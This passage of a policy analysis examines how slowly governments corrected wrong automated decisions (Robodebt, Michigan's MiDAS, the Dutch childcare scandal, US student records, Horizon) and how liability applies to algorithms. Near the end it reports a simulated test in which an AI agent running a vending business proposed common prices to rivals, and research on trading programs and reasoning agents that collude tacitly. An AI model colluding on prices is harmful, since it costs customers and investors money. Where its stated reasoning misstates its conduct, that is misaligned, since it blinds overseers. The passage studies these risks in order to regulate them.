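Brunnermeier also proposes replacing finely tuned rules with blunt, strict ones. Regulators who write detailed rules assume they know how firms will respond, and each detail gives a clever opponent something to exploit. Rules written by the authorities' own AI would not help, because the public could not understand them. Simplicity has some theoretical support. In a model by the economist Gabriel Carroll, an employer who wants the best guaranteed result but doesn't know everything a worker could do should pay the worker a fixed share of output.

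Brunnermeier gives the example of value-at-risk, a common measure of how much a firm could lose on all but its worst days. Suppose a limit based on this measure ignores the worst 1% of days. A program that earned $1 million on 199 days out of 200 and lost $100 million on the other would make money on average and appear riskless by this measure. A cap on the total size of the firm's positions would do more to contain the loss, and a program could not avoid the cap by concentrating its losses in the worst 1% of days.

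Blunt rules have loopholes too. If a bank must hold $5 of its shareholders' money against every $100 of assets, however risky, it has a reason to choose risky loans over government bonds, because the loans pay more interest and require the same $5. In April 2020 the Federal Reserve temporarily exempted government bonds and deposits at the central bank from such a rule because it was discouraging large banks from holding them during the pandemic. Brunnermeier concedes that blunt instruments "tax good and bad risk alike" and calls the exemption a retreat.

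For those who want to avoid this retreat, Brunnermeier suggests that supervisors vet firms' AI models and influence the goals built into them. The precedent is not encouraging. A 2004 agreement let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, found that differences between banks' calculations could move a capital ratio of 10% up or down by as much as two percentage points.

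Banks now generally face detailed rules and a simple limit as a backstop. The limit still constrains a program that games the detailed rules, and those rules discourage banks from filling the limit with their riskiest loans.

### What strictness costs

Suppose firms invent 1,000 products. Of these, 990 are each worth $10 million to the people who use them, and ten each cause $500 million of harm. Approving all of them produces a net benefit of $4.9 billion. A screen that stops eight of the ten harmful products, but also a fifth of the useful ones, raises this to about $6.9 billion. If each harmful product caused only $200 million of harm, the same screen would reduce the net benefit from $7.9 billion to about $7.5 billion. Screening is therefore worthwhile when the failures are very large, even if the examiners are mediocre and block some useful products.

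This favours different regimes for different products. A fully collateralised bet on the weather can go on sale with a certificate, since its worst outcome is known. A product that relies on borrowed money, or whose losses have no clear limit, should need approval, and the seller should have to show how it behaves in a crisis. Regulators could intervene if a product reaches the market and does visible harm. Premise 5 fails for products under such a system, because supervisors could keep a product off the market without understanding it.

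None of the four regimes deals well with products that are safe individually but dangerous in combination. A seller cannot prove anything about what its competitors will sell next year, and a buyer cannot learn it from a prospectus. Only an authority with data from many firms can check whether they all depend on the same lender or AI model, and authorities have barely begun to collect that data. As of 2026, regulators largely do not understand these combined risks, though more because they have not asked for the data than because they could never understand it.

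## How long governments took to correct wrong automated decisions

The sixth premise of the sceptical argument is that when regulators and other public bodies fail to prevent wrong automated decisions, the remedies come too late or repair too little. Most of the evidence comes from welfare agencies, because several have made tens of thousands of wrong decisions using computers, and courts and inquiries later established what happened and when.

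### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim what it believed were welfare overpayments. A program took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period such as a year, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Anyone whose figures did not match had to explain why. If they failed to, the government demanded money from them.

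Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the program calculates a debt of A$6,500 that she does not owe. An expert witness to the later inquiry wrote in The Conversation that the method worked especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

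The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said that the plan would need new legislation. By March, the proposal for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

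People who received the demands complained, and community lawyers took up their cases. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals repeatedly rejected averaging. But the tribunal did not publish these decisions, each one settled only one person's debt, and the department did not appeal to a higher level, where a ruling would have been public. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that several inquiries by oversight agencies also failed to stop the scheme. One was by the Ombudsman, and the government used the resulting report to defend the scheme. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later found that the Ombudsman's report resulted from deception involving the Department of Social Services.

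Legal aid lawyers brought test cases in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, the department reduced the applicant's debt to zero, which left the court with little to decide. In the second, the government conceded that November that the debt had no legal basis, and it stopped relying on averaging alone. It began refunding people in 2020.

In June 2021, the court approved a class action settlement that provided a further A$112 million. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and published thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. The lawyers reopened the case, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people registered for a share, according to SBS. Fixed payments of A$1,000 or A$1,750 each are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action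 settlement*. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

### Michigan's fraud detector

In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a program to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a decision of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. When the program found a discrepancy between a claimant's records and an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't reply within 10 or 14 days, the program treated that as proof of deliberate fraud. It also treated certain multiple-choice answers as proof, even from people who wrote that they had made a mistake. The program then demanded repayment with a penalty, seized tax refunds, and took money from wages.

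The same court explained in another ruling that MiDAS divided a quarter's pay evenly over 13 weeks when an employer had not given weekly figures. Robodebt made the same mistake but averaged income over a longer period.

Patti Jo Cahoo received benefits in the first half of 2013 and chose to get messages online. In 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she no longer had much reason to check. In May 2015 it found her guilty of fraud because she had not answered, and demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

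Claimants' lawyers, local reporters and Sander Levin, who represented part of the state in Congress, raised concerns. By April 2015 more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge, according to an audit that FOX 17 (2016) reported. Claimants sued agency officials in federal court that year, and in August the agency stopped using the program to decide fraud cases.

The state then had to find out how many of the decisions were wrong. *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (FOX 17, 2016) reported that a first review of 22,427 cases overturned 93% of them, a figure that became famous. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) covers the full review, in which the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 cases that the program had decided alone, or about 34,000. In most of the reversed cases,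 people had received too much money but had not meant to cheat. The program was therefore better at finding overpayments than the headlines suggested, but no part of its code could judge intent.

Another 22,589 cases had gone from the program to a human investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those. The comparison is rough because the investigators may have received different kinds of cases. Staff could use the same decision rules as the program, which may be why human review removed only some of the errors. A consultant had advised the agency to have the program recommend decisions and leave examiners to make them, and also to end a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

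About 7% of the disputed findings (4,955) had been through an appeal. People with the other findings depended on the state to reopen their cases. The agency began refunding $20.8 million in 2017, and in February 2019 it was still looking for about 500 people it owed, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

Refunds did not repair all the harm the accusations caused. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost homes and cars or went bankrupt. In January 2024, a court approved a further $20 million to be shared among about 3,000 of them.

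### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays much of the cost of childcare for working parents, who must pay the rest. For years, the tax agency reclaimed a whole year's benefit from parents who could not prove they had paid their full share. A mother who had received €10,000 and lacked receipts for €500 could have to repay the full €10,000. The tax agency also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the childminding agency they used. In 2014 it did this to more than 200 families using an agency in Eindhoven.

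Computers played a smaller part in the Netherlands than in Australia or Michigan. From 2013, a model trained on past cases gave applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, although the system did not show why a score was high, and then applied the all-or-nothing rule themselves.

A lawyer for the Eindhoven parents raised the alarm, and two members of parliament and two news organisations pursued the matter for years. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the tax agency, wrote a memo saying that the agency had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors ignored it. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation that August, and Palmen's memo became public only in 2020.

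The country's highest administrative court, which had long upheld the all-or-nothing rule, abandoned it in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, "Unprecedented Injustice", in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Palmen, now the minister responsible for the repairs, signed the progress report that the Dutch Ministry of Finance (2026) sent to parliament in February.

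By the end of 2025, officials had assessed nearly all of the more than 69,000 applications for compensation, according to a government letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Every parent they recognise as a victim receives at least €30,000. Answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), parliament's upper house, give an average payment of about €40,400 and a total of more than €1.7 billion, which implies about 42,000 parents. Some parents are still claiming for further losses, and 286 more applied to do so in April and May 2026. The Dutch government aims to finish compensating all parents financially by the end of 2027.

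### Foreign students' records in the United States

In mid-March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security began comparing the names of about 1.3 million foreign students with a national crime database, which includes missing persons and people who were arrested but never charged. Andre Watson, a senior official, described the process under questioning in *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025), from the US District Court for the District of Columbia. The comparison produced about 16,000 matches, which staff cut to about 6,400 by removing cases of mistaken identity. They sent these names in batches to the State Department, which decides on visas.

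Homeland Security sent one batch of 735 names to the State Department on the afternoon of 1 April. The State Department replied in less than 24 hours and asked Homeland Security to end the records of students who had no valid visa. Fifteen minutes later, a Homeland Security official ordered the termination of everyone on the list. That is 1.2 seconds per person, the same as the average time Cigna's doctors spent on each refusal. Watson said that staff had scrutinised each record earlier, when they sorted the matches by charge and outcome. The list still included Akshar Patel, who had only a reckless driving charge, which a court had dismissed and he had already disclosed to the government.

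The government later found only 23 false matches, so the computer had identified more than 99% of the students correctly. The decisions were wrong because an arrest or a dismissed charge does not show that a student has broken visa conditions.

In all, the government terminated about 5,500 records without warning the students, compared with about six in all of 2024 (*Bushireddy v. Lyons*, US District Court for the District of Columbia). Students sued almost immediately, filing more than 100 lawsuits in at least 23 states, and judges issued temporary orders in more than 50 cases (TRT World, 2025). On 25 April the government announced that it was reversing the terminations (Har and Brumback, 2025, *ICE is reversing termination of legal status for international students around US*). It restored the records of all the affected students, including those who had not sued (KVIA).

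The repair was quick but incomplete. The State Department did not restore the visas it had revoked, according to AIP's *Visa and immigration policy*, and some students had already left the country. The final rulings came much later. In *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026), a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in July 2026 that the government had acted unlawfully towards a student, 15 months after ordering it to restore the student's record.

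### The correction times compared

The correction times below do not include the time people waited for money.

| Case | First wrong decision | Stop | Correction time | Official finding | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | November 2019 | 4 years 4 months | July 2023 | Refunds from 2020, further compensation from late 2026 |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | August 2015 | 1 year 10 months | December 2016 | Refunds from 2017, damages in early 2024 |
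| Dutch childcare benefits | 2005 | October 2019 | About 14 years | December 2020 | Lump sums from 2021, some claims still open |
| US student records | March or April 2025 | 25 April 2025 | 3 to 6 weeks | February 2026 | None sought in the main cases |

The Dutch starting date is the most debatable. It is the earliest year the compensation scheme covers. Counting instead from the 2014 action against the Eindhoven families would give about five and a half years. The official finding for the students is the final ruling in Patel's case, although judges had said in temporary orders the previous April that the terminations were probably unlawful.

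These four cases are not a random sample, because governments hold inquiries into errors that were large and lasted a long time. The table omits mistakes that an agency noticed and fixed in a week, as well as errors that nobody has found. It therefore cannot be used to estimate an average correction time, but it shows how long correction can take when an agency resists.

Michigan took less than two years to stop the automatic decisions but more than ten to pay damages. This evidence supports premise 6 more strongly for compensation than for stopping the decisions.

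### What separated the fast correction from the slow ones

The number of wrong decisions per day does not explain the difference in correction time. Under Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from about 270 people a day on average. The US government ended about 180 records a day, if it spread them over a month. Both numbers were large enough for people to notice.

The students usually learned of the decision at once. Mansi Reddy Bushireddy's record ended on 4 April 2025, her university told her the next day, and she sued on 11 April. In Michigan, Kristen Mendyk said she did not learn until 2017 of fraud findings from 2013 and early 2014, because the agency had written to an old address. In Australia, people received a demand for money straight away, but many had no way to tell that the calculation behind it was unlawful.

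The students also had nearly identical claims, so a judge in one state could borrow the reasoning of a judge in another. Robodebt cases were similarly alike, and one ruling on averaging would have settled the main question for everyone. The Australian government avoided that ruling for years by not challenging the tribunal's decisions and by cancelling the debt in the first test case. The American government also tried to avoid rulings by arguing that the students' lawsuits were pointless because it had restored their records. Judges almost unanimously rejected this argument because nothing prevented the government from doing the same thing again.

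Warnings from inside the government made little difference. Australian officials had legal advice before the scheme started, Michigan had its consultant's report, and the Dutch tax agency had Palmen's memo. Australian officials detected the fault almost immediately, but spent nearly all of the four years and four months deciding what to do about it. The Royal Commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. Assuming the demands went out at a steady rate, about 280,000 fewer people would have received one if the government had stopped the scheme then. The true figure may be higher, because the scheme began as a small pilot.

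A government that expects to save A$1.7 billion has a strong reason to ignore legal doubts about its program. It also benefits when the people affected have to prove it wrong. Robodebt examined payments going back to 2010–11, so a person could need payslips several years old to disprove a debt. Michigan treated a failure to respond as guilt, and Dutch parents had to document every payment. In the American student cases, by contrast, the government had to give the court the record behind each decision. Patel's record was largely a few emails and a list of names, which was enough to damage the government's case.

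The type of harm probably also mattered. American judges grant emergency orders mainly when money could not repair the harm later. A student who might have to abandon a degree and leave the country easily meets that test, but a person with a false debt usually does not, because the state can refund the money, even though she may lose her home in the meantime. The students were also better able to challenge the decisions, since many had their universities' support and could pay a lawyer, while many people in the other three cases were poor enough to need benefits. The judge in Bushireddy's case observed that there were surely many more such stories, because only students with the means to sue could do so.

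### What simple programs reveal about AI

Most of these decisions came from very simple programs. Robodebt divided one number by another, and the decisions about the American students came from comparing two lists. The judge in the Michigan case called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Any lawyer who obtained the rule could have explained within an hour what was wrong with it. The long delays are therefore weak evidence about opaque AI, and mainly show what happens when a government applies a bad rule to many people and does not want to stop.

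The Dutch risk model is a partial exception, as is a Rotterdam program trained on past investigations to rank welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. The city used the program from 2017 until 2021 and suspended it after criticism from the city's auditors. A woman whom investigators visited could not tell that they had come because of her score, or which of the program's more than 300 inputs had raised it. Anyone with payslips and a calculator can refute the Robodebt example, but showing that a risk score is unfair requires comparing many people's scores, which usually only the agency has.

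Machine learning is therefore likely to make faults take longer to detect. It would also give a reluctant agency a better excuse for delay, because officials could say they were still studying the model.

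## Remedies after the harm: reversal, appeal, compensation and liability

After an agency stops a faulty program, it still has to deal with the wrong decisions the program made. It can undo them or pay for the damage, and a court or regulator can punish those responsible or order changes to the program. The slow repayments in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands support premise 6, that remedies come too late or repair too little, but some remedies have been much faster.

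### What each remedy needs

Every remedy requires someone to detect the error. The other requirements differ.

| Remedy | Known victim? | Known wrongdoer? | Something to restore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the decision | Usually | No | Yes |
| Appeal | Yes, and the victim must act | No | Yes |
| Compensation from public money | Yes | No | No |
| Damages through a lawsuit | Yes | Yes, or someone the law makes liable | No |
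| Fine or other punishment | No | Yes | No |
| Order to change or delete the system | No | Only someone who controls it | No |

A wrongly stopped welfare payment is fairly easy to remedy, since the agency knows whom it harmed and can restore the money. A trading error that costs a million investors a few dollars each is much harder to remedy. Few of them would know they had lost anything, and investigators might never work out whose program caused the error.

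### Cancelling trades after the flash crash

Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades soon after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The SEC's chairman, Schapiro (2010), told senators in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* that, as the markets closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price 60% or more away from the last price before that period. The decision affected 326 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds.

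Nobody had to prove fault. The exchanges had records of both sides of every trade, and American share trades then took three days to settle, so the shares and the money had not yet changed hands.

The 60% threshold treated investors with almost the same losses very differently. Suppose a share traded at $40 just before 2:40. An investor whose computer sold it for $15.90 got it back, while one whose computer sold it for $16.10 lost $23.90 and had no remedy. FOW notes that the exchanges let many more trades at badly depressed prices stand.

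The exchanges also chose the price threshold for cancelling trades after the event. In an order that September, the SEC (2010) explained that when an error involved five or more stocks, the rules let exchanges cancel trades as little as 10% away from the earlier price or choose a higher threshold. Investors therefore could not know during the crash which trades the exchanges would cancel. One exchange, BATS, said that choosing the percentage delayed the announcement.

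A lower threshold would have helped more sellers but harmed some buyers. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of the $40 shares at $15 during the crash and resold them at $35 a minute later, for a profit of $20,000. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader has sold shares it does not own and must buy replacements at $40, for a loss of $5,000. Traders who fear this have a reason to stop buying in a crash, when sellers most need buyers. Four commenters on the new rules wanted exchanges to correct the price instead of cancelling trades. If the exchange raised the purchase price to $28, both trades could stand, and the trader would still make $7,000.

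The SEC still allowed erroneous trades to be cancelled but approved fixed thresholds, such as 30% when an error involves 20 or more stocks and 10% when it involves between five and 19. One commenter warned that a trader could deliberately raise the threshold by causing an erroneous trade in one more stock. Fixed thresholds are still arbitrary, but traders know them before they trade.

### Quashing the Horizon convictions

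Britain reversed hundreds of criminal convictions at once in the Post Office Horizon case. Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that the Post Office used from 1999, sometimes showed money missing from branches when none was. The Post Office prosecuted many of the people who ran those branches for theft or false accounting. These were not strictly automated decisions, because people decided to prosecute, but the software's figures often settled the outcome. Courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence.

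At first, courts reconsidered the convictions case by case. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, referred 77 convictions to the appeal courts, which overturned 69. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 together but upheld three because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon's data, according to Eastern Eye's *Court of Appeal quashes 39 convictions in Post Office Horizon scandal*. By January 2024, courts had overturned about 93 convictions in a little over three years.

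The UK Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* (2024) quashed every remaining conviction that met a list of conditions, without individual hearings. Caithness Business' *Post Office Horizon System Offences Act 2024* (2024) gives some of the conditions, including who brought the prosecution and whether the offence was connected with Post Office business. Officials assessed 1,002 people and found that 611 had at least one quashed conviction, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026). At the courts' earlier pace, clearing that many people would have taken about 20 years. Under Scotland's own law, officials identified 64 quashed convictions among 100 cases, according to the Scottish Government's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024 implementation* (2026).

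Officials still had to work out whom the English law had cleared. The UK government's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) lists 944 records of possible victims, 40 of which contained too little information to trace the conviction. Seventeen months after the Act took effect, officials had notified 574 of the 611 people they had identified as cleared, so a few dozen may not have known that their convictions had been quashed.

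The Act cleared people in bulk, probably including some who were guilty. The Court of Appeal upheld three of 42 convictions in its 2021 judgment, or about 7%. The same share of 611 people would be about 44. This estimate is rough because the 42 were not a random sample and an upheld conviction does not prove guilt. Some lawyers objected to Parliament overruling courts. But leaving more than 500 innocent people with criminal records for years would have been worse. The Act did not apply to convictions that the Court of Appeal had already considered, so someone who appealed early and lost could be worse off than someone with a similar case who never appealed.

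Compensation took much longer than quashing the convictions. By the end of July 2026, the government and the Post Office had paid about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 people, an average of about £125,000, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). Most of these people had never been convicted but had covered false shortfalls with their own money or suffered other losses. Legal fees for running the schemes had reached £126.1 million by the end of June, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). Fixed payments are faster because claimants who accept one do not need to prove each loss. In the largest scheme, more than 9,300 people had accepted one.

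That scheme received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021 and another 12,192 afterwards. If it had closed in March 2021, it would have missed five out of six claimants.

Holding individuals responsible has been even slower. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* (2026) reports that the police had eight suspects and were focusing on perjury and perverting the course of justice.

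### How many errors survive when few people appeal

An appeal corrects only the decisions that someone contests. The research organisation KFF found that people appealed fewer than 1% of the claims that insurers on the federal marketplace refused in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56% of the refusals they reconsidered. The private Medicare plans mentioned earlier had much higher rates, with about 12% of refusals appealed and 82% of those reversed. Suppose an insurer refuses 100,000 claims and 20,000 of the refusals are wrong. If each successful appeal corrects a real error, then:

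errors that survive = wrong refusals − (appeals × share that succeed)

At the marketplace rates, there are at most 1,000 appeals, of which 440 succeed, leaving 19,560 errors uncorrected. At the Medicare rates, 9,840 of 12,000 appeals succeed, which still leaves 10,160 errors, about half the total. The insurer profits from uncorrected errors. If the average refused claim is worth $500, the 19,560 errors left at the marketplace rates save it about $9.8 million.

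An insurer or agency could correct many more wrongful refusals by using successful appeals to look for faults in the program. If most of the 440 refusals had the same cause, it could find and reopen every other refusal with that cause, as Michigan did with its fraud findings. Patients would not have to complain, and a regulator could require the insurer or agency to reopen the cases.

Online platforms handle appeals on a far larger scale. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users why they removed or restricted a post. In the first 100 days of the EU's public database of these reasons, the eight largest social media platforms reported about 353 million decisions. Platforms must also let users complain free of charge for six months, and they may not use software alone to decide the complaints. By early 2026, according to the European Commission, users had contested about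 165 million decisions over roughly two years, and platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%.

These figures show that a complaints system can correct tens of millions of decisions, but they do not measure the overall error rate, because users mostly contest decisions they think are wrong. Independent dispute bodies offer a further check, but they reviewed only about 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in about half the cases they closed.

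### The right to an explanation

People are more likely to appeal successfully if they know why a decision went against them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment of her. Dun & Bradstreet would not explain the assessment properly and said its method was a trade secret.

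The court held that she was entitled to know how the company had used her data to reach that result, in terms she could understand. The company could explain how much the result would have changed if her data had been different, but handing over a complex formula would not be enough. If it told her she would have passed with €300 more monthly income, for instance, she could check whether it had recorded her income correctly. When a company claims part of the explanation is secret, it has to show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

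The ruling helps most when the data about a person is wrong, and less when the data is right but the rule is unfair, because an explanation given to one person does not show how the system treats everyone else. Establishing the right took years of proceedings over a phone contract, though other applicants can now rely on it.

### The responsibility gap and strict liability

Someone who has suffered a loss may also want whoever caused it to pay. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a learning machine causes the loss, there may be no one to hold responsible. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could predict and control what it did. But a machine that keeps learning may act on rules that nobody wrote or foresaw, so it would be unfair to blame the programmer and pointless to blame the machine.

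This is a serious problem for moral blame but a much smaller one for compensation. Strict liability makes people pay for harm even when they were not at fault. Many legal systems apply it to the owners of dangerous animals. A legislature could apply it to any organisation that uses an automated system, since the organisation chose the system, profits from it, and can insure against its mistakes or switch it off.

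Strict liability also gives the organisation a reason to be careful even if nobody understands the system. Suppose a program saves a company $3 million a year but causes $4 million of harm. If the company has to pay for all the harm, it will stop using the program. But if only one victim in a hundred claims, the company pays about $40,000 and keeps using it. A court would have to multiply each award by 100 to restore the incentive, and few legal systems would allow that. The incentive also weakens if the harm could exceed everything the company owns, unless the law requires the company to buy insurance.

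In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to cover fault-based claims about AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against organisations that use AI therefore still depend largely on each country's law.

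The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further in some ways. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it was not careless. The injured person normally has to prove the defect and its link to the harm, but courts can presume either in several situations. For example, they will presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply with a court order to disclose relevant evidence. They can also presume a defect or its link to the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the person shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

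The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own. A patient harmed by an AI system's wrong prescription might therefore have a claim against the system's manufacturer, but a person with a false welfare debt or an unfair credit score would generally have to rely on other laws.

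Regulators can sometimes order a company to delete a model, which does not require finding each victim. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters. Staff had followed or publicly accused some of them. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using such systems for security for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and the models built on them. These terms protect future shoppers but do nothing for those whom staff had already accused.

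### Trading programs that collude without agreeing

Liability is hardest to apply when a system does harm without breaking any existing rule. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market where this happened. In the main version, two trading programs are given an asset's eventual value. Other investors trade without using that information, and a market maker adjusts the price in response to orders.

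The paper's formulas show why the two programs would gain from restraint. Suppose people expect the asset to be worth $100, the programs know it will be worth $112, and every 100 shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys 400 shares, the price rises to $108, and each makes $1,600. If each buys only 300, the price rises to $106 and each makes $1,800. But if one program cheats by buying 450 shares while the other buys 300, the price rises to $107.50. The cheating program then makes $2,025 and the other makes $1,350, so restraint lasts only if something discourages cheating.

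Dou and colleagues did not tell the programs to cooperate and gave them no way to communicate. Each program saw only the previous price and value and the current value, and learned by trial and error which of 15 order sizes paid best. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, and each run continued until neither program had changed its strategy for a million trading periods. They measured collusion as:

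$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}$$

Here π is the programs' average profit, π_N is the profit under competition, and π_M is the profit if they acted as a single firm. In the example, a profit of $1,700 per program gives a value of 0.5. The programs' average value was well above zero across a wide range of market conditions.

They reached this result in two ways. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored news about the asset's value, prices revealed how aggressively the programs had traded. The programs learned to trade cautiously after a modest price move and aggressively after a large one, so a program that cheated set off a period of fierce competition that lowered everyone's profits. The researchers call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

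When prices were less informative, the programs colluded through what the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a program estimates that a large order will earn $10 and a small one $9, and gives each new result a weight of 1%, as in the main simulations. Leaving aside the value of future trades, an unlucky loss of $200 on the large order lowers its estimate to $7.90. The program switches to small orders and rarely tries the large one again, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky gain of $200 would raise the estimate to $11.90, but the program would keep placing large orders, and their ordinary results would bring the estimate back down. Errors caused by bad luck therefore last longer than those caused by good luck, and both programs become too cautious. This caution earns both of them more money, even though neither is punishing the other.

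Both kinds of collusion made prices less accurate and trading more expensive. The victims differ, according to Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*. When there is little random trading, the programs profit mainly from investors who ignore news about value, such as people who follow price charts. When there is a lot of random trading, they profit mainly from the people doing it.

These results come from a simulation, and the programs needed at least 20 million trading periods to learn. Collusion weakened as the number of programs increased. Brunnermeier cites research in which language models coordinated less than simple learning programs like these. Real markets may therefore have less of this collusion than the simulation did, but regulators would not find it by looking for emails between traders.

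### Why the law has trouble with collusion by algorithm

*Operational Agency* (2026) explains that section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, requires proof of an agreement between competitors. In the case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, prosecutors can argue that the landlords joined a conspiracy by handing their pricing to the same company. The simulated traders had no such company in common, and they also lacked the intent that laws on market manipulation often require.

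In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Brown (2025) objects that collusion, by definition, requires a secret agreement. This is partly a dispute about a word, since investors lose the same money whatever the conduct is called. But it also raises a fair question about what the programs did wrong. A human fund manager who trades cautiously after a bad loss breaks no law, and the law does not generally require anyone to trade aggressively. Petrol stations have long raised the same difficulty, because one can match the price across the road without communicating with its competitor.

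Some AI agents leave evidence of what they did. In a February 2026 test by the company Andon Labs, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending business and proposed common prices to its rivals. It later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked", according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026). If the law made a company answerable for what its agent wrote, a court could treat such an exchange much like messages between people.

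Written reasoning is less useful as evidence when agents do not contact each other. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that models which reason in words tend to collude tacitly, but that their stated reasoning is too unreliable to prove it. It proposes requiring such agents to pass behavioural tests before they make market decisions. It also notes that California has made it easier to bring a collusion case without direct evidence of a conspiracy.

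Existing rules still apply to AI in much of finance. Michael Clements of the US Government Accountability Office told Fortune (2025) that lending rules apply equally whether a lender uses AI or a pencil. That is true of lending, where the law already prohibits certain results, such as discrimination. Existing rules help less here, because they prohibit the result only if there is an agreement or intent behind it.

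Brunnermeier suggests reversing the burden of proof and basing liability on outcomes. A regulator would have to show only that a market looked uncompetitive. The trading firms, which have the programs and the data, would then have to show that their programs had not colluded. Deciding what competition would have looked like is difficult. Dou and colleagues could calculate competitive profits because they had designed the market, but in a real one, a high profit might also reflect luck or better research.

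Firms could defend themselves by letting examiners test their programs. An examiner could simulate an aggressive rival and see whether the program retaliated. This test would detect the first kind of collusion, which relies on retaliation, but miss the second, in which nobody retaliates. The examiner could also check whether a program passes up profitable orders, such as by buying 300 shares when 450 would earn more. But a firm may have good reasons for caution, such as a limit on how much it can afford to lose.

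Given that uncertainty, making firms give up the excess profit would be fairer than punishing them for wrongdoing. Returning the money to its owners would still be difficult. In the example, an investor who sold at $106 instead of $108 lost $2 a share but would have no reason to suspect it.

### Payments by AI agents

Payments by AI agents raise a simpler version of the same problem. An agent that shops for someone may buy the wrong thing or pay a fraudster. Breeden said in June 2026 that industry and regulators still had to decide how customers give consent, especially to a series of purchases, and who pays for mistaken or fraudulent transactions. The British Treasury planned to consult on how payment rules should change.

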